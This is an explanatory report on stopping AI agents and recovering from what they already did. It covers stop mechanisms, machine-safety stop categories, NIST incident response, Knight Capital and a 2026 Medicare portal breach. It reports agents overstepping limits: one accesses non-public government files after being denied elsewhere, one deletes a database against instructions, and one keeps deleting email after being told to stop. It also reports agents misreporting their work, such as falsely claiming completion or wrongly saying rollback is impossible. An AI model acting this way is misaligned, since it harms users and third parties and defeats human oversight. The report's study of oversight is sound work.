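# Stopping an automated action and recovering from what it already did

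## An automated action and the effects it leaves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other software, such as editing files, sending emails, booking travel or running code. When an agent gets something wrong, a person can usually stop it, which prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. Somebody still has to find out what the agent changed, repair what they can and tell the people who need to know.

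The matter has become more pressing because people supervise agents differently as they get used to them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that newer users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it next stops). Anthropic interprets this as beginners checking each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced users are still overseeing the agent, but when they step in late, some of its actions have already had their effects.

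### How an agent works

Anthropic admits in the same study that there is no agreed definition of an agent. For its count, the company defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. An older Anthropic engineering guide, *Building effective agents*, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the sequence of steps beforehand and a language model fills in some of them, whereas in an agent the model picks the next step as it goes. Nobody therefore has a full list of an agent's actions before it starts, and finding out afterwards what it did depends on the records that the software kept.

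The model by itself only writes text. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for its models, describes how that text leads to actions. A developer first gives the model a list of tools, which are programs it can call, with a note on what each one does and how to address it. The model writes a message addressed to one of these programs, the program runs, and its response goes back into the conversation. The model then runs again with that response in view, and the loop continues until it writes a message that marks the end of its turn. A single request to outside software, such as one to edit a file or send an email, is a tool call. Builders often add a stopping condition as well, such as a maximum number of rounds.

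Inside the loop, the model's picture of the world depends on what the tools report and on how it reads those reports. The software engineer Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, retells a case from July 2025 in which that picture came apart. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line, to move the files in a folder into a new sub-folder. The command to create the sub-folder failed. The agent carried on as though it had worked and issued a move command for each file, and since there was no folder to receive them, the moves destroyed the files one by one. It then listed the contents of the original folder, found nothing there and reported this stage of the work complete. An empty folder is, after all, what a successful move would have left. (The user's own post is no longer online, so the account is second-hand.)

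### What an action leaves behind

The move command in that story was an action, and the loss of the files was its effect. An effect is a change that an action makes in the world, including what other people learn from it. A tool call is over in a second or so, but its effect can last for years. One call can also have several effects. Saving a shared document changes the file and may inform everyone who opens it that afternoon.

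OpenAI lists side effects that its models should keep to a minimum, including buying a ticket, sending an email, deleting a file, changing an outside document, and widening someone's permissions. A less obvious one is fetching a web page when the request carries private data. In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit and gives her income and social security number. The model finds a page that recommends visiting a web address with both numbers written into it. Opening that address would send both numbers to whoever runs the site, although a crude classification would treat it as reading and assume it changes nothing.

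*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) builds this point into a five-level scheme that sorts agents' actions by how far anyone can undo them. The scheme applies a level to a call's consequences as well as to the visible result it leaves. The paper's plainest example is a public message, which someone can delete, but people who read it may still know what it said. Some effects allow restoration to an earlier state, while others allow at best compensation, such as a refund.

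How easily an effect can be undone also depends on where it falls. In another incident from July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the working database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, although he had told it to touch nothing. Vanlightly recounts that the agent then told him a rollback would be impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a March 2026 article in the trade publication IT Brew, reports that a Replit spokesperson credited saved checkpoints for the recovery. It also cites Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells rollback software for agents, who cautions that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation's own systems are harder to undo. His remark is easier to credit because he is describing the limits of a product his company sells.

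It is hard to establish how often agents take actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic looked at 998,481 tool calls made through the service that lets outside developers build on its models, and 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email sent to a customer. This percentage is uncertain because Claude did the labelling and Anthropic could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. Nearly half the calls also came from software engineering, where an earlier version of a file is often available. The more important limitation here is that the study judged each call in isolation. An edit to a document looks reversible, but if the agent's next twenty calls send that document to twenty people, the edit has consequences that nobody could have predicted by looking at it alone.

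### On whose behalf, and with what permission

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf and authority it acts. The term comes from law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the American rules, agency arises when a principal agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person consents. Both parties in this definition are persons, and an AI system is not legally a person, so the rules do not simply carry over to it. They are still the most developed account of what it means to act for someone else.

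AI companies have borrowed this vocabulary. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These include the businesses that build on Anthropic's platform and the users of what they build. Claude should also give weight to the interests of third parties, but it does not work for them. A customer who receives an agent's email is usually a third party, and so is a colleague who shares a document with the person who started the agent. Waghmare and Sufi use "principal" differently, for the actor whose existing authority and recovery tools are being assessed.

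Authorisation covers which actions the principal has permitted, on what, for what purpose and until when. Principals seldom spell all of this out, and the law does not require them to. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority includes acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In an example from the teaching text Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent sent across the country with a package may buy petrol for the trip at the principal's expense, but may not sell a house. In a harder example, a man engages an agent to sign a contract for some collectable books, and the seller has slipped in a clause that would send the buyer's old claims for schoolyard bullying to private arbitration instead of a court. The agent has authority to buy the books but not to accept that clause, although both need only a single signature.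 A principal can revoke authority at any time, and according to the American Law Institute, the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

OpenAI asks for something more explicit, a "scope of autonomy" that sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or accessing data) and when the model must pause for approval. The scope must also include a time limit, after which the model must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London booked through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the model proposes flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, local transport, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing the task. Once the user agrees, the model must keep to those terms even if departing from them seems to be in the user's best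 interest. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully behave as the document requires.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that users delegate through short, loose requests such as "fix a piece of code", which leave the agent a good deal of discretion about how to do the work. The researchers ran a classifier over 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in a way its user didn't expect. Some users complained that agents went beyond the request or took consequential steps without approval. The researchers don't present this as a failure rate, since people are more likely to post about frustrating experiences. The posts do show that users object to how an agent did a job, whether or not it got the job done.

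Permission in this sense is separate from technical access. An agent connected to a company's mail account can send any message to any address, whatever the company intended when it connected the agent. Neither access nor permission determines whether a mistake can be remedied, and Waghmare and Sufi begin their paper with this point.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company asks an agent to update a shared price list and email it to 40 customers, but the agent gets the prices wrong.

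| Time | What happens | Emails sent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The agent writes wrong prices into the shared document | 0 |
| 09:01:00 | The agent starts emailing the list, at ten emails a minute | 0 |
| 09:02:30 | Someone notices the error | 15 |
| 09:03:00 | A person presses stop | 20 |
| 09:03:30 | Sending ends | 25 |
| 09:10:00 | A colleague edits another paragraph of the document | 25 |
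| By 09:20:00 | Three customers have ordered at the wrong price | 25 |

The company is the agent's principal. It authorised an update to the document and an email of the result to 40 named recipients. The customers and the colleague are not principals in this task, though the mistake affects 25 of the customers and the document that the colleague edits. If the edit took one tool call and each email took another, the agent made 26 calls, all of which worked as requested. No error message would have appeared, because the fault was in the prices, not the software.

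The effects are more varied than the calls. The document contains wrong prices. Twenty-five customers have a copy of the list, those who opened it have formed a belief about what the goods cost, and three have acted on that belief. The document also contains the colleague's legitimate edit from 09:10, which is not an effect of the agent's mistake. The colleague may not have known that anything was wrong.

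It is tempting to ask simply whether the company can undo what happened. That runs together at least four questions, which can have different answers:

- What did the stop prevent? Fifteen customers received no email, but five of the 25 emails left after the person had pressed the button.
- What can the company put back? The document had correct contents of some kind before 09:00, and it has had a second author since.
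- What do the recipients keep, whatever the company does to its own files or to the messages it sent?
- Who may write to them? The company asked for one email to each customer, containing a price list. It has not asked the agent for a correction, an apology or a cancelled order.

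## What a stop command ends

A stop prevents the actions an agent has not yet requested. An action is in flight, rather than completed, if the agent has requested it but its effects have not yet occurred, or have occurred but nobody has confirmed them. For example, an email that the agent has just handed to a mail server is in flight and may well reach the customer after the agent has stopped.

People use "stop" for several interventions, from typing the word into a chat window to switching off a computer. These affect different parts of the system, and the weakest may not affect the running action at all.

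### When the stop is only a message

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, found an agent deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the chat. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing deletion commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, killed the relevant processes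 there.

Accounts differ on how much Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. Both accounts are based on her posts, so the case is better evidence about stopping an agent than about how much damage it did.

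Yue explained that her real inbox, unlike her small test inbox, was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can still process it. By her account, her instruction to wait was lost in the process. That would explain why the agent started deleting without approval, but not why it continued after three new messages. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 suggest a reason. That version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of phrases that trigger an abort (OpenClaw, 2026). Before then, the software presumably passed such messages to the model as ordinary text.

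Under the default setting described in OpenClaw's *Command queue*, an ordinary message sent while the agent is working reaches the model only after the current tool calls have finished, and it does not abort them. This documentation is later, and the February version may have behaved differently. The model must then read the message and obey it. With a recognised stop phrase, the surrounding software ends the run regardless of what the model would have done next. By 6:01 Yue had plainly withdrawn the agent's permission, but it still had access to her inbox.

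OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists twenty English stop phrases, including all three that Yue typed. A phrase works only if it is the whole message, and "Stop deleting my email," which a frightened person might easily write, is not on the list. In other products, a setting determines when the agent receives a message. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes one mode in which a new message goes to the agent while it works and another in which the message waits until the current turn is over. A stop request sent in the waiting mode would arrive after the work it was meant to prevent.

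### Four forms of stop

| Form of stop | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the current step | The response or tool call in progress | Queued requests, background programs, sub-agents |
| Ending the process | The agent's program and its loop | Requests that other services have received, programs the agent started separately, jobs scheduled elsewhere |
| Withdrawing credentials | New requests to the service concerned | Requests that service has already accepted, work on other services and on local files |
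| Clearing queued work | Tasks that have not started | The task now running, and any queue that the command does not cover |

GitHub documents the first form in unusual detail for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. If the user has queued requests, each press of Ctrl+C removes one of them. Once the queue is empty, the next press cancels the operation in progress. A user with three queued requests therefore has to press four times, and the agent keeps working until the fourth. Pressing Escape when the agent is asking for permission refuses only that request, and the agent continues with the rest of the job.

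Cancelling in Copilot CLI leaves in place every change the agent has already completed. Rewinding files to an earlier point is a separate function, available only when the agent is idle. Confusingly, both use the same keys. Pressing Escape twice cancels if the agent is working, but opens a list of earlier points to return to if it is idle.

OpenClaw also clears the queue before it ends the active run, but a single command does both. If it ended the run first, the queue could start the next task before the stop was complete. In a shared session, the command stops only the tasks the sender has the right to cancel, so a colleague's request can remain in the queue.

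Sub-agents are agents to which the first agent hands part of its work. OpenClaw keeps them in a separate queue, with room for eight at a time by default, and scheduled jobs have their own queue. Its stop command applies to one session, so it may not reach either. Stopping programs that the agent has started in the background takes a different command. OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to issue it, but this may not help if the agent has stopped responding to instructions. In the Hermes agent, however, typing /stop kills all running background processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*.

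Ending the process worked for Yue because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. But it can leave scheduled work pending. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes Anthropic's notice about scheduled tasks in Cowork, its agent for general office work. If the app is closed when a task is due, Cowork skips the task and runs it automatically once the user reopens the app, so closing the app only postpones the task. Ending the process also can't recall a request that another company's server has already received. It may make the outcome harder to determine, because the server's confirmation no longer has a running program to return to.

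A credential is whatever lets the agent into a service, such as a password or an access key. Withdrawing it blocks new requests from every program that relies on it, including sub-agents and scheduled jobs the user has forgotten, so it often stops more than a stop button does. It can take a while to work, because some services issue temporary passes that remain valid until they expire. Another drawback is that an agent locked out of a mailbox to stop it sending messages also can't list the ones it already sent.

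### How much happens before the stop works

Nobody stops an agent at the instant it goes wrong. A person has to notice, decide what to do and then wait for the stop to take hold, and the agent keeps working through all of it. If it works at a steady rate, the number of effects before the stop is:

**effects = rate × (detection delay + decision delay + stopping delay)**

In the price-list example, where the agent sends ten emails a minute, the three delays are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 minutes:

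**10 × (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 25 emails**

The job was 40 emails, so the stop prevented 15.

Noticing the error a minute sooner would have prevented ten emails, while a button that worked instantly would have prevented five. The sending rate matters at least as much as these delays. At ten emails a minute the whole job takes four minutes, so a stop that took effect after four minutes would have prevented nothing. At a hundred a minute the agent would have finished in 24 seconds, more than a minute before anyone noticed the error.

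The rate in the formula must be the rate of effects, which can be far higher than the rate of tool calls. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot was meant to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. A single call like that can delete hundreds of emails, and a stop that waits for the current call to finish lets all those deletions go through. The formula also does not account for how much each effect matters, or for the wrong prices in the shared document, which were already there a minute before the first email.

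A person who approves each action beforehand avoids these delays if they spot the mistake in time to refuse it. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes this as the default in Claude Code, which must ask before it modifies code or systems. Users can waive this requirement for routine tasks, and experienced users often do. According to the same framework, people can stop Claude whenever they want. That helps with the last delay in the sum, but someone still has to notice a reason to stop.

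### Stopping at once or finishing first

Suppose an agent is inviting eight people to a meeting and has sent five invitations when somebody presses stop. An immediate stop leaves five people expecting a meeting that the other three don't know about. An orderly stop first finishes the unit of work, meaning a set of actions that only make sense together, so the agent sends the last three invitations before it halts.

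Whether the agent should finish sending the invitations depends on why the user stopped it. If the meeting details are right and the user had another reason, finishing does no harm and avoids confusion. If the agent picked the wrong day, finishing would misinform three more people. Whether it may cancel the five invitations already sent without asking depends on its permissions. The price-list emails are a simpler case because each customer can use the list even if the others don't have it. The agent can finish the email it is writing and then stop without leaving anything half done, although any errors in the emails it sent will remain.

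A stop command can leave every file intact but the overall task half done. When a Copilot CLI user cancels, the agent finishes any file write already in progress, so that no file is corrupted, and abandons the remaining changes. If the agent was renaming a function in six files and had reached the third, all six files will be intact, but the program may no longer run.

Engineers face the same choice with machinery, and their standards name the options. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them:

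- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop makes each joint of a robot arm brake as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm follows the path until it stands still.

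IEC's *BS EN 60204-1* (2018), the standard behind these categories, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the particular machine. The stop must end the dangerous motion as quickly as practicable "without creating other hazards", so the standard does not always require the fastest stop. Resetting the emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. If the risk assessment calls for it, a stop command must work from any of a machine's control stations. Yue in effect had two control stations, her phone and her Mac mini, but could stop the action only from the Mac mini.

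Killing an agent's process resembles a category 0 stop, and letting it finish its unit of work first resembles category 1. Pausing an agent that keeps all its access is closer to category 2. One important difference is that stopping a saw blade ends the danger from its motion, but stopping an agent that has already sent 25 emails leaves those emails with customers. The IEC also classes emergency stops as complementary protection, not the primary means of reducing risk. That seems right for an agent's stop button too, since so much can happen before anyone presses it.

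European law has a vaguer version of the same idea. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14* as consolidated on 27 July 2026, cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which an ordinary email assistant probably isn't. The people who oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. For the meeting, it could reasonably mean that either none or all of the invitations have gone out, but it's hard to see how five out of eight would qualify. The ability to disregard, override or reverse the system's output is a separate item in the same list, so a provider can't meet that requirement with a stop button alone.

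### Stops that nobody has to press

OpenAI requires a time limit in its "scope of autonomy", which its rules call a shutdown timer and which stops an agent even if nobody has noticed a problem. This is useful when people have left an agent running and forgotten it, but it does little about fast mistakes. The 24-hour limit in OpenAI's London booking example would not have helped with the price list, where the whole job takes four minutes. To limit the damage to 20 emails, the company would have needed a limit of two minutes from the first email, which would also have cut off a correct run halfway.

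The IEC standard also requires a machine to stop automatically when its wireless control loses control of it for longer than the risk assessment allows, and regaining control must not restart the machine. An agent could follow the same rule if its software could tell that the user had lost control. That would have been difficult in Yue's case, because her messages appeared in the chat as usual but had no effect.

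OpenAI's rules also require a model that hands part of a task to sub-agents or outside parties to ensure that they keep to the same scope and respect any later change to it, including a stop-work request. The same applies to any sub-agents that those sub-agents use. These rules come from the October 2025 edition. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* reports that a revision that December added principles for teenage users, so the wording on stops may have changed too.

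The rule on sub-agents makes the first model responsible for passing the stop on, which it can do only while it is running. If a user kills its process, as Yue did, sub-agents on other machines may never receive the stop command. OpenAI partly allows for this by recommending that scopes be recorded in structured fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce them. Software that checks the deadline before passing on a sub-agent's request can refuse any request made after it, even if no model told the sub-agent to stop.

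## Why recovery is a separate task

In the price-list example, even an instant stop would have left 20 customers with the wrong prices and the shared document uncorrected, and pressing the button again would not have fixed either problem.

The argument for treating recovery as a separate task has two premises:

1. A stop changes only which actions happen from then on.
2. The effects of completed actions persist without the agent running.

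Stopping an agent, by definition, only prevents further actions, so any effects that last without the agent's help remain. Some effects do need that help. If an agent keeps a greenhouse vent open by resending a signal every minute, the vent closes soon after the agent stops, though any plants that froze overnight stay dead. Such cases are rare in office work, where a sent email or a completed payment needs no further action from the agent.

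Recovery also requires different information. Someone could stop the agent knowing only that the prices were wrong and which agent was sending them. To repair the damage, the company must know the right prices, which 25 customers received the wrong ones, who has ordered since and what the colleague changed at 09:10. The agent may be a poor source for this. In the Gemini CLI case, the user asked the agent to reverse what it had done, and it apologized and made muddled attempts to account for files in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly would not want such an agent to attempt a repair, in case it did more damage. That seems right for an agent that is mistaken about its own actions. But an agent that sent wrong prices because somebody gave it an old spreadsheet may still have an accurate list of recipients.

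Recovery also requires different powers, because a stop acts on the agent and a repair acts on whatever the agent changed. The company controls its agent and its document, but the emails are in its customers' mailboxes. Recovery is also slower. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, notes that when the previous edition came out in 2012, organisations usually dealt with an incident within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

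### When aborting also undoes

Databases look like a counterexample, because one command can both stop a transaction and undo its changes. A transaction is a group of changes that a database treats as one unit, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose the agent is updating 40 prices in one transaction, and somebody aborts it after the 25th. The database discards all 25 changes and keeps the old prices.

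This works because, until the transaction ends, the database keeps what it needs to restore the old values and normally hides the unfinished changes from everyone else. The transaction ends with a commit, which makes the changes permanent and visible to other people. Before the commit, nobody else has relied on the new prices, so discarding them harms no one. If the agent's program crashes halfway through, the database discards the unfinished changes automatically.

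An abort therefore both ends the remaining work and restores the old values. The database can restore them because it has the necessary information and controls every value involved. That is a good reason to use transactions where they fit, but stopping and restoring are still separate tasks.

After the commit, there is nothing left to abort. Someone has to write the old prices back in a new transaction or return to a saved copy, and by then other people may have used the new prices. Engineers use "rollback" both for aborting an unfinished transaction and for returning to an earlier saved state. Lemkin's rollback at Replit was the second kind, since the agent had already deleted his data. If the connection fails just after the agent requests a commit, the agent can't tell whether the commit went through until it checks the database.

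An abort also works only inside the database. If the agent emails new prices to 25 customers before the commit and somebody then aborts, the database returns to the old prices, but the customers still have emails listing prices that were never committed.

If an agent's whole job runs as one transaction, it can block other people from changing the same records until the job finishes, which may take hours. Engineers often split long jobs into several transactions that commit separately. This kind of sequence is called a saga, and it needs its own method of undoing the earlier steps.

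### Harm that continues after the stop

Some actions keep causing harm after they are completed. An agent might share a folder with the wrong person, who can then read files that colleagues add after the agent has stopped. Or it might publish a faulty software package, which other people's computers continue to download. Removing that person's access or withdrawing the package is part of recovery and separate from stopping the agent, even though the harm may continue until somebody does it.

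If an agent has given an outsider access to a folder, closing the folder is a new action, and the person who takes it needs control of the folder, which control of the agent doesn't provide. Stopping the agent may even remove the quickest way to close the folder. Stopping and recovery are easy to confuse when both involve access. A person can easily withdraw the agent's own password, which stops the agent, and forget to withdraw the outsider's access, which would correct one of the agent's effects. Neither step affects what the outsider has already read.

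The objection is right, though, that some corrective actions are as urgent as the stop itself. A wrong figure in an archived report may do no more harm next week than today, but an open folder exposes more the longer it stays open. A company that calls everything after the stop "cleanup" may get to the urgent ones too late.

### What recovery consists of

Recovery from the price-list mistake has five parts:

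- Establish what happened: which prices the agent changed, who received them and what people have done since.
- End continuing effects. The document will mislead anyone who opens it, so the company should close it or mark it as wrong, even before it has the right figures ready.
- Preserve the record, including the wrong version of the document, the sent emails and the agent's log of its tool calls.
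- Repair the document without losing the colleague's paragraph, and settle what to do about the three orders.
- Tell those affected, which means the 25 customers and also the colleague, who may have relied on the prices.

Security teams have long divided this work in a similar way. The 2012 edition of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* put containment, eradication and recovery in a single phase. The 2025 revision puts containment and eradication in a function called Respond, and recovery in a separate function.

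| Term | Meaning in the 2025 guidance | Nearest equivalent for an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Preventing the incident from expanding | Stopping the agent and closing any access it gave to others |
| Eradication | Mitigating the effects, for instance by deleting malware or disabling breached accounts | Removing harmful things the agent left behind and fixing what caused the mistake |
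| Recovery | Restoring systems to normal operation and confirming that they work | Restoring documents and data, then checking them |

Containment includes some corrective actions as well as the stop itself. NIST uses "recovery" more narrowly than this report does, because it places investigation and much of the notification under Respond. Response and recovery can also overlap, since Nelson and colleagues allow recovery to begin "during or after" the response. They want everyone involved to know which authorisations each recovery step requires.

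NIST wrote this guidance for security incidents, and every example of an incident in the 2025 introduction involves an attacker. The wrong price list would hardly count as a security incident, because the agent had permission to edit the document and send the emails. Eradication also matters less when nobody is trying to stay hidden in the system. The advice on keeping records and on the order of steps applies better, since people can lose evidence or repeat a mistake even without an attacker.

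### Why the order matters

Restoring data before stopping the agent can allow the same error to happen again. If someone corrects the price list at 09:02 while the agent is still working, the agent may check the document, find that it differs from the list it is sending and write the wrong prices back. Stopping the agent first doesn't always prevent this. If the wrong prices came from an old spreadsheet, the next run will use the same spreadsheet. Nelson and colleagues therefore advise organisations to fix the root cause before they put a restored system back into use. They also recommend checking backups before restoring from them. A backup made at 09:01 would contain the wrong prices.

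Restoring data before recording what went wrong can destroy evidence. If the company overwrites the wrong list and keeps no copy, it may struggle to work out what a colleague who opened the document at 09:05 saw. NIST advised teams in 2012 to start recording facts as soon as they suspected an incident and to timestamp every step. Where possible, one person should do the technical work while another keeps the record. The guide also recommends keeping logs for a long time, because an organisation may not discover an incident until months later.

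Stopping an agent can destroy part of the record of what it did. NETSCOUT's *Understanding NIST SP 800-61*, a page from a company that sells network-monitoring products, says that shutting down a computer ends an attack but loses whatever was only in memory, whereas disconnecting the network cable preserves it. An agent's list of tool calls could be lost in the same way if it exists only in the running program. In the price-list case, it would be foolish to delay the stop to save that list, because ten more emails go out every minute and the mail server probably keeps its own list of them. If it can do so just as fast, the company could cut off the agent's access to email and leave its program running.

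A company can tell people about the problem at any stage of the recovery. A customer who learns at 09:05 that the prices are wrong can hold off ordering, even if the company doesn't yet know the right ones. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough investigation may delay the return to normal work, and they leave organisations to balance the two.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose order router was an ordinary program with fixed rules, not an AI agent. The case is still one of the best documented examples of people trying to repair a system before stopping it. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that closed the case brought by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

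The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of its eight servers but missed the last, which still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, a new type of order switched that function on. It was meant to stop sending smaller orders once the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the rest, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

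Staff saw large positions building up when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from, because the account also collected positions from other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. Further orders then activated the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

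Removing the wrong code produced more unwanted trades because the team did it on a live system. If they had disconnected the router first, the mistake would only have delayed them. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Before trading opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the disused function, which was a clue to the problem. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody consulted them once the trouble began.

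When the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them later. Stopping the orders didn't close these positions, and their value kept changing with the market. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on them. The SEC gives only the total loss, which doesn't show how much a faster stop would have saved or how much depended on how Knight disposed of the shares.

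Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, those trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Knight could close its own positions, but that would not change the prices other investors had already received.

### The Medicare portal, 2026

By the time anyone noticed the Medicare breach, there was apparently nothing left to stop. In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent that lacked some of the safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. After the agent was denied non-public data on one Australian agency's site, it opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages that the Australian government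 released on 23 November to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
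| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

Some reports give 18 June for the access and 11 August for the discovery, probably because of the time difference with California.

The impact appears to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI reported that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The agent had also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or kept any access. These are mostly OpenAI's findings, although Services Australia searched its logs to check them.

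From August, OpenAI knew what its agent had done but could not close the portal, while Services Australia could close it but didn't know there was a reason to. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach. The agent had not created the weakness in the portal, but OpenAI had known about it for about a month before Services Australia received any warning.

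ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first can avoid wasting other people's time on false alarms, but Services Australia had to make its own checks anyway and could have begun them in August. OpenAI also sent the warning to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency then took four days to confirm the problem and close the portal, so the government caused part of the delay.

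The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in late September and announced an Australian task force. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have informed those affected much sooner and said it had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that without OpenAI's email the breach might never have come to light.

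Stopping the agents could not establish what they had already done, and finding that out took longer still. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agents' contact with three other government sites as apparently normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, some of it non-public. The company was by then reviewing about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, which cost more than US$500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide.

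Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said this let the company warn the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another improper access.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted the recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare incident, including mandatory reporting when AI systems behave in ways their developers did not intend. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in parliament that companies had until then decided for themselves whether to report such incidents. The fullest account in English, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, is a news aggregator's version of the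 story. It reports that the agent had broken no current law and that companies which report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The government had not yet decided how quickly they would have to report.

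## Restoring, compensating and effects with no remedy

The agent that entered the Medicare portal created a small test file on the server and also read non-public statistics. An administrator can delete the file, but no deletion can make the statistics unread. An effect of a mistaken action can have one of three outcomes:

- Restoration is possible if some available action, called an inverse, returns the affected thing to its earlier state.
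- Compensation is possible if no inverse is available but a further action leads to a different state that is still acceptable, such as a refund minus a fee.
- An effect is irreversible if no available action achieves either.

An action a changes the state s to a(s). An inverse b restores the original state, so b(a(s)) = s. A compensating action c produces a state that differs from the original, so c(a(s)) ≠ s, but is good enough. Somebody has to judge what is good enough, and the people affected may disagree.

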